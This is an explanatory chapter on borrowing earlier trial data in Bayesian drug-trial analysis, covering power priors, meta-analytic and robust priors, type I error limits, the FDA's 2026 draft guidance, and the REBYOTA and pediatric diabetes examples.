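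## Borrowing earlier data in drug trials

Drug developers rarely have thousands of similar cases, but they often have a few earlier trials of the same drug, or the placebo groups from trials of other drugs for the same disease. Regulators now accept some analyses that combine such data with the results of a new trial, a practice statisticians call borrowing.

In 2013, Dominique Baeten and colleagues published a trial of the drug secukinumab in 30 patients with ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Only six received a placebo. The placebo group could be this small because eight earlier trials had recorded how more than 500 similar patients did on a placebo. The researchers summarized those trials as a beta(11, 32) prior for the placebo response rate, which has a mean of 26%. One of the six placebo patients improved, as did 14 of 23 patients on the drug. With the prior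 included, the estimated response rates were 24% on the placebo and 59% on the drug, and the probability that the drug was better was 99.8%.

A beta(11, 32) prior carries as much weight as data from 43 patients, so the researchers counted more than 500 earlier patients as 43. The main difficulty in borrowing is deciding how much to discount the earlier data.

### Counting each earlier patient as a fraction

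The simplest discount is the *power prior*, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000. The statistician raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power δ between 0 and 1:

prior for the new trial ∝ (likelihood of the earlier data)^δ × starting prior.

Suppose y₀ of n₀ patients recovered in an earlier control group. If the recovery rate is p, the likelihood is proportional to p^(y₀)(1 − p)^(n₀ − y₀). Raising it to the power δ multiplies both exponents by δ, so each earlier patient counts as a fraction δ of a new one. Setting δ to 1 pools the two groups, and setting it to 0 ignores the earlier one. If 60 of 200 earlier patients recovered and δ is 0.2, the earlier data count as 12 recoveries among 40 patients. With a starting prior that adds no patients of its own, the result is a beta(12, 28) distribution.

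The 40 is the prior's *effective sample size*, the number of patients in the new trial who would provide as much information as the prior. Ji (2026) explains in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that this is a + b for a beta(a, b) prior. The idea is the same as in Greenland's test of converting a prior into data, but here the data exist and we must decide how much they should count.

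The power prior is easy to understand, but someone has to pick δ, and its value stays the same whatever the new trial finds. A statistician could treat δ as unknown and estimate it, but one earlier trial and one new trial provide little evidence about how much such trials usually differ.

### Learning the discount from several trials

Several earlier trials provide better evidence, because their control groups show how much the recovery rate varies from trial to trial. Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues used this in 2010 to construct the *meta-analytic predictive prior*. They work with the logarithm of the odds of recovery, θ = ln[p/(1 − p)], and assume that the values for the J earlier control groups and the new one all come from the same normal distribution:

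θ₁, …, θ_J, θ_new ~ N(μ, τ²).

The prior for the new trial is the distribution of θ_new given the earlier results. If τ is known, μ has a flat prior, and each earlier estimate θ̂ⱼ has standard error sⱼ, this is

θ_new ~ N(μ̂, τ² + 1/Σwⱼ), where wⱼ = 1/(sⱼ² + τ²) and μ̂ = Σwⱼθ̂ⱼ / Σwⱼ.

The term 1/Σwⱼ is the uncertainty about the average trial, and it shrinks as earlier trials accumulate, but τ² does not, because even someone who knew the average exactly could not tell how far the next trial would be from it. τ² therefore limits the effective sample size of the earlier data. At a recovery rate of about 30%, an estimate of θ from n patients has a variance of about 1/(0.21n), so the limit is 1/(0.21τ²). If τ is 0.3, about 95% of trials have control rates between 19% and 44%, and an unlimited number of earlier trials would count as no more than 53 patients. If τ is 0.1, the limit is 476.

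In practice τ is unknown and needs its own prior. With only two or three earlier trials, the data hardly constrain τ, so the prior for τ largely determines how much the analysis borrows.

### When the new controls disagree with the earlier ones

Patients and medical care change, so a new control group may do much better or worse than the earlier ones. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, defines *prior-data conflict* as new data that are notably inconsistent with the prior. The beta(12, 28) prior predicts about 15 recoveries among 50 new controls, with a standard deviation of 4.8. A count of 25 is two standard deviations above that and would raise suspicion, while 30 would be hard to reconcile with the prior.

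Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed a *robust* version of the meta-analytic predictive prior in 2014, which allows for the possibility that the earlier trials are irrelevant:

robust prior = w × (prior from earlier trials) + (1 − w) × (vague prior).

The weight w is the probability, before the new trial, that the earlier data apply to it. Bayes' rule updates this weight by multiplying the prior odds w/(1 − w) by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the new control results under the prior from earlier trials, divided by their probability under the vague prior.

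Suppose w is 0.8, the prior from earlier trials is beta(12, 28), and the vague prior is flat. If 15 of 50 new controls recover, this result has a probability of 0.081 under the first prior and 0.020 under the second. The odds in favor of the first prior rise from 4 to about 17, and the weight on the earlier data rises to 94%. If 25 recover, the probabilities are 0.011 and 0.020, and the weight falls to 69%.

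The table shows how this affects a comparison with a new drug. In the first case, 45 of 100 patients on the drug recover, against 15 of 50 new controls. In the second, 55 of 100 recover, against 25 of 50.

| | Control rate, first case | Probability that the drug is better | Control rate, second case | Probability that the drug is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 31% | 96% | 50% | 72% |
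| Robust mixture | 30% | 98% | 44% | 89% |
| Power prior, δ = 0.2 | 30% | 99% | 41% | 97% |
| Full pooling | 30% | 99.6% | 34% | over 99.9% |

In the first case, the earlier controls agree with the new ones, and borrowing makes the estimate more precise without changing it much. If success requires a 97.5% probability that the drug works, the trial would fail without borrowing and succeed with any of the three methods. In the second case, patients on the drug did only five percentage points better than the new controls. Pooling makes the drug look almost certain to work, because most of the pooled controls come from a time or place where patients did worse.

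The robust mixture reduces this error but doesn't remove it. It protects best when the earlier and new data differ greatly. If 30 of the 50 new controls had recovered, the weight on the earlier data would have fallen to 19%, and the estimated control rate would have been 57%, close to the observed 60%. A moderate difference is more dangerous because it can change the conclusion while still looking like chance.

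### Why borrowing does not increase power

A drug company wants to borrow earlier data mainly to have a better chance of success with fewer patients. Annette Kopp-Schneider, Silvia Calderazzo and Manuel Wiesenfarth state the difficulty in the title of their 2020 article, *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials are typically not possible when requiring strict type I error control*.

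The reason is easiest to see with a single estimated benefit, measured in standard errors. Suppose a company plans a trial with 80% power to detect a benefit of 2.8. Without borrowing, the trial succeeds if the estimate exceeds 1.96, which happens 2.5% of the time if the drug does nothing. An earlier trial of the same size found a benefit of exactly 2.8, and the company borrows from it with δ = 0.25. The prior is then N(2.8, 2²), and the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5% whenever the new estimate exceeds

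1.96 × √1.25 − 0.25 × 2.8 = 1.49.

Borrowing has lowered the cutoff from 1.96 to 1.49. If the true benefit is 2.8, the trial now succeeds 90% of the time instead of 80%. But if the drug does nothing, the trial succeeds 6.8% of the time instead of 2.5%. To get back to 2.5%, the regulator has to raise the required posterior probability to 99.1%, which returns the cutoff to 1.96 and the power to 80%.

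The earlier results were already fixed when the new trial began, so they can only change which new results count as success. A company could get the same 90% power without any earlier data by asking for a significance level of 6.8%. Making the amount of borrowing depend on the new data doesn't help either, because the simple cutoff in this example is a *uniformly most powerful* test. No other rule with the same type I error rate has a better chance of detecting a benefit of any size. The "typically" in the title allows for problems in which no such test exists.

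The limit also applies to borrowing controls, although it can seem not to. Suppose a trial has 50 control patients and 100 patients on the drug, and uses the beta(12, 28) prior for the control recovery rate. If the true control rate is 30%, as it was in the past, the type I error rate is only about 1%, and borrowing raises the power to detect a recovery rate of 45% from about 45% to 60%. But if patients now recover half the time with or without the drug, the trial would declare a benefit about one time in five. Strict control means keeping the type I error rate below 2.5% whatever the true control rate is, and a threshold high enough to do this removes the gain in power.

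### Whether the type I error rate is the right yardstick

A Bayesian can accept all of this and reply that 6.8% is the wrong probability to use, because it is the chance of success if the drug does nothing, and the earlier trial is evidence that the drug does something.

Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 new drugs do nothing and the other 100 have a benefit of 2.8. An estimate of exactly 2.8 in the earlier trial is about 50 times as probable for an effective drug as for a useless one, so about 85% of drugs with this result are effective. If 1,000 such drugs each go through a new trial, about 680 effective drugs and 4 useless ones pass without borrowing, compared with about 770 effective drugs and 10 useless ones with borrowing. Many patients would accept about 6 more useless drugs in exchange for about 90 more effective ones.

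The calculation assumes that the earlier result is unbiased and applies to the new patients. If the result were irrelevant to them, 900 of the 1,000 drugs would still be useless in the new trial. Borrowing would then raise the number of useless drugs that pass from about 22 to 61, and the number of effective drugs that pass only from 80 to 90. Regulators like the type I error rate partly because they can calculate it without first deciding how relevant the earlier data are.

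In its draft guidance, the FDA largely accepts the Bayesian reply for trials that borrow. It advises against using the increase in the type I error rate to measure how much a prior contributes. It says that judging borrowing by what happens when there is no effect is "philosophically inconsistent" if the prior assumes that there is one. It also points out that methods such as the robust mixture borrow less when the new results are close to zero and the earlier ones were not. This last argument is weaker when the new and earlier results conflict moderately, as the example with 25 recoveries shows.

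### What the FDA proposed in January 2026

The FDA had promised the drug industry this guidance as part of an agreement on the fees that companies pay for reviews. It concerns trials whose main conclusion comes from a Bayesian analysis. In such a trial, the company usually declares success if

Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that would count as beneficial, and c is the required posterior probability. The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c.

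One is *calibration to the type I error rate*. For a trial meant to show that a drug is better than its comparator, a is zero, and the company sets c so that the overall type I error rate stays at 2.5%. In simple cases it can calculate c directly, and in others it simulates thousands of trials. The FDA considers this suitable when the company uses Bayesian methods to run a complicated adaptive trial without borrowing, or when the prior contains little information.

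The trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, published in 2020, worked this way. If the two groups are the same size and the vaccine prevents a fraction VE of cases, the vaccinated group's share of all cases is θ = (1 − VE)/(2 − VE). The prior for θ was beta(0.700102, 1), whose mean corresponds to 30% efficacy. It counted only as much as 1.7 observed cases, and its 95% interval ran from a vaccine that multiplied cases 27-fold to one that prevented 99.5% of them. Success at the final analysis required a probability above 98.6% that efficacy exceeded 30%, a threshold chosen to control the type I error rate. The vaccine group had 8 cases and the placebo group had 162, which gave an estimated efficacy of 95%. Almost any prior would have led to the same conclusion, so although the trial shows that regulators accept Bayesian calculations, it doesn't show that they accept much borrowing.

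Another way is *direct interpretation of the posterior probability*. If the prior accurately summarizes the existing evidence, a 98% posterior probability that the drug works means there is a 2% chance that it does not. The company and the FDA then decide whether 2% is small enough. This approach can suit a trial that borrows earlier data, but it depends heavily on the prior.

The remaining way is to *weigh benefits and risks*, possibly with a formal loss for each kind of mistake. The FDA gives no formula, but the simplest version is easy to derive. If approving an ineffective drug costs L₁ and rejecting an effective one costs L₂, approval has the smaller expected loss when the probability P that the drug works satisfies

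P > L₁ / (L₁ + L₂).

Requiring a 97.5% probability that a drug works before approving it implies that a wrong approval is 39 times as bad as a wrong rejection. For a fatal disease with no other treatment, someone might think a wrong approval is only four times as bad, which would lower the threshold to 80%. Such ratios are as personal as any prior, though they concern values instead of facts.

If the FDA agrees that a trial need not meet the usual error rate, the company has to report other measures. One is *Bayesian power*, the probability of success averaged over a prior for the true effect. In the example with a planned benefit of 2.8, averaging over the N(2.8, 2²) prior gives 65% without borrowing and 72% with it, compared with 80% and 90% if the benefit is exactly 2.8. Another measure is the share of successful trials in which the drug really works. The FDA wants companies to calculate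 these measures under several priors, including pessimistic ones, not just the prior they will use in the analysis.

### What a borrowed prior has to satisfy

The FDA asks for a strong justification whenever a company wants to borrow evidence about its main question. The company should explain why a trial without borrowing is not practical and why the earlier data are relevant. It should review all the relevant evidence, including any that suggests the drug does not work, and describe each source it left out and explain why. It should set the rules for choosing studies before it searches for them. The FDA prefers data on individual patients because they let a company adjust for differences between the old and new populations. It also considers randomized comparisons safer to borrow than control groups alone.

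The company also has to report the prior's effective sample size across the plausible range of results. This number can exceed the number of patients in the earlier study if outcomes vary more in the new population. The company should simulate trials in which the prior is wrong, including some in which the drug has no effect, and plan to repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. It can use formal expert elicitation to decide how much to borrow, but it should consult the FDA first.

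The FDA says sceptical priors may be appropriate when closely related drugs have repeatedly failed, or when a new drug is unlikely to be much better than an existing one, though it adds that they have not been standard practice. In trials with repeated analyses, they can replace the usual corrections to the stopping rule, as Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed in 1994. A company has little reason to volunteer a sceptical prior for any other purpose, and the FDA does not require one.

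### REBYOTA and its phase 2 trial

The FDA's main example of borrowing from an earlier trial is REBYOTA, a preparation of gut bacteria from donated stool. It is meant to stop *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, from reinfecting patients who have had repeated infections. The manufacturer, Rebiotix, planned two phase 3 trials of about 300 patients each. But the FDA had decided in 2013 not to enforce its usual paperwork for doctors who gave such patients stool transplants, and Rebiotix had trouble recruiting people for a trial in which they might receive a placebo. It instead proposed to run one phase 3 trial and borrow from its phase 2 trial through a hierarchical model, with the amount of borrowing depending on how similar the two trials' results were.

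| | REBYOTA | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 19 of 43 (44.2%) | 19.9 points |
| Phase 3 | 126 of 177 (71.2%) | 53 of 85 (62.4%) | 8.8 points |
| Phase 3 with borrowing | 70.6% | 57.5% | 13.1 points |

The percentages are the share of patients without a recurrence after eight weeks. The phase 3 results alone, with a flat prior, give about a 92% probability that REBYOTA is better than the placebo. Borrowing the earlier data raised the probability to 99.1%. Rebiotix and the FDA had agreed that a probability above 97.5% would count as one successful trial and that one above 99.93% could substitute for two. REBYOTA met only the lower threshold, and the FDA approved it in 2022. Ferring Pharmaceuticals' *Highlights of Prescribing Information* gives doctors the 99.1%, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 24.0 percentage points for the difference between REBYOTA and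 the placebo.

The two thresholds corresponded to type I error rates of 0.125% and 2.5% without borrowing. The FDA therefore did not require the analysis with borrowing to meet the usual error rate.

Borrowing raised the estimated difference by lowering the estimated placebo rate from 62.4% to 57.5%. The estimate for REBYOTA barely changed. Pooling the two placebo groups would have given 56.3%, so the model's estimate was about four fifths of the way to full pooling. Yet the placebo rates in the two trials differed by about two standard errors, a moderate conflict of the kind that is hardest to handle. A plausible reason for the difference is that patients generally needed at least two recurrences to enter the phase 2 trial but only one to enter phase 3, and people with more past recurrences would be expected to relapse more often.

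A simple check is to borrow the difference between the groups instead of the rate in each. This is safer when patients in one trial were sicker overall, because both groups in that trial share the disadvantage. Averaging the two trials' differences, weighted by precision, gives 11.6 points and a 98.4% probability that REBYOTA is better, which still meets the lower threshold. But if each phase 2 patient counted as half a patient, the probability would be 96.4% and the trial would have failed. The evidence favours REBYOTA, but whether the trial passed depended on how much weight the phase 2 data received.

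The borrowed data also changed during the FDA's review. The two trials had used different rules for which patients to include in the analysis, so FDA reviewers asked Rebiotix to apply the phase 3 rules to the phase 2 trial. This raised the estimated difference from 12.3 to 13.1 points and the probability from 98.6% to 99.1%. The conclusion stayed the same, and the change made the trials easier to compare, but it came after the results were known.

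The 99.1% is the probability of a benefit of any size. Adewuni and Gao (2022), in *FDA Review of Effectiveness and Safety*, also gave the advisers who discussed the product the probabilities of larger benefits: 93% that REBYOTA helped at least 5 more patients in 100 avoid a recurrence, and 71.5% that it helped at least 10 more. These figures are more useful to a doctor than a single verdict, though they depend on the same borrowing of earlier data.

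### Adult evidence for children with diabetes

Borrowing is attractive in children's medicine, where trials are small and adults have often taken the same drug for years. The FDA cites applications to extend the use of two type 2 diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, to children. The reviewers accepted that the disease progresses differently in children but judged the underlying biology similar enough to borrow adult results. The Bayesian analyses served as supporting evidence, and the main conclusion did not depend on them.

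In 2023, Lori Laffel and colleagues published a single trial of both drugs in 158 patients aged 10 to 17. Compared with a placebo, empagliflozin lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by 0.84 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.50. Linagliptin lowered it by 0.34 points, with an interval from a 0.99-point reduction to a 0.30-point increase. The FDA approved empagliflozin for children aged 10 and over, but not linagliptin.

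The linagliptin result shows how much borrowing can matter. Suppose the adult trials suggested a reduction of 0.6 points. A prior centred on that figure, with about nine tenths as much weight as the children's trial, would bring the probability of a benefit in children above 97.5%. The adult trials involved thousands of patients, so without a discount they would have easily outweighed the children's results. The FDA warns that undiscounted adult evidence would often meet the success criterion before any child had taken part. It therefore suggests a prior centred near the adult benefit but much wider than the adult data alone would give.

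### Comments on the draft and other regulators' positions

Companies mostly welcomed the proposal and wanted it to go further. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* that two American industry groups, PhRMA and BIO, objected to wording that seemed to favour children's medicine and rare diseases. BIO argued that combining relevant earlier results could be more efficient than running several separate trials that ignore them. Both groups feared that the documentation would discourage companies from using Bayesian methods. PhRMA's complaint is reasonable for priors that contain little information, since there is less to justify, but much less convincing for an informative prior, which can turn a failed trial into a successful one.

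The American Academy of Pediatrics was more cautious. It wanted the FDA to recognize that adult data may be more relevant to teenagers than to small children, and suggested distinguishing patients by age and weight. The drug company EMD Serono asked for a rule that, in trials not calibrated to the type I error rate, companies state beforehand how often they will examine the results. This would make it easier to judge the effect of repeated looks, which matters most if the prior is doubtful.

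Some Bayesians have the opposite complaint, that the FDA still relies too much on error rates. Ji reports that the biostatistician Frank Harrell thinks combining Bayesian decisions with limits on the type I error rate causes confusion, because people deciding about a drug need the probability that it works. Ji adds that the effect of calibrating a Bayesian rule this way is not yet clear. BIO asked the FDA to say when it expects calibration, but did not object to the practice itself.

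The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a short summary for companies, labels the guidance a draft, and no final version appears to have followed. The draft is not binding, and the final version will contain only recommendations.

The FDA has allowed borrowing for medical devices for much longer. In its final 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials, the agency's device centre explained that a device often works by a physical mechanism with local effects, so results for an earlier model can be a good guide to a slightly modified one. The centre preferred priors based on data to priors based on opinion. It expected companies to calculate the type I error rate, but allowed a higher rate than usual when there was good prior information. The 2026 draft for drugs goes further by letting a company and the FDA agree not to calibrate to that rate at all.

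European regulators have been more cautious. In its 2006 guideline on small trials, the European Medicines Agency accepted that Bayesian methods could help when data were scarce, but considered prior assumptions often undesirable in drug licensing. It recommended trying a range of reasonable priors. An international guideline from 1998, which both the European agency and the FDA adopted, permits Bayesian methods if the reasons for using them are clear and the conclusions are robust. Al-Faruque reports that, according to the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, the European and Chinese agencies are the only regulators besides the FDA to have published guidance or reflection papers on these methods.

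### Choosing the studies and the discount

None of these rules determines which studies to borrow from or how much they should count. In the worked example where 25 of 50 new controls recovered, the probability that the drug is better falls from 89% to 81% if the initial weight on the earlier trials is 50% instead of 80%. Nobody can calculate that weight using data from a single earlier trial. More complicated methods have more such settings, such as how different two results must be before borrowing stops. The FDA acknowledges that this flexibility can make a particular choice harder to justify.

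The choice of studies can also introduce bias. A company with eight earlier control groups could find reasons to exclude the three in which patients did best, which would make its drug look better against the remaining five. Listing the excluded studies makes this easier to notice, but a critic still needs to know enough about the disease to judge the reasons.

The FDA suggests that it can help to choose the method of borrowing before anyone has seen the results of the trials that will supply the data. Often this is impossible because the results are already known. Rebiotix had finished treating patients in the phase 2 trial of REBYOTA before the phase 3 trial began, and it proposed borrowing only after recruitment had gone badly. By then the company and the FDA could both see that the phase 2 results favoured the product.
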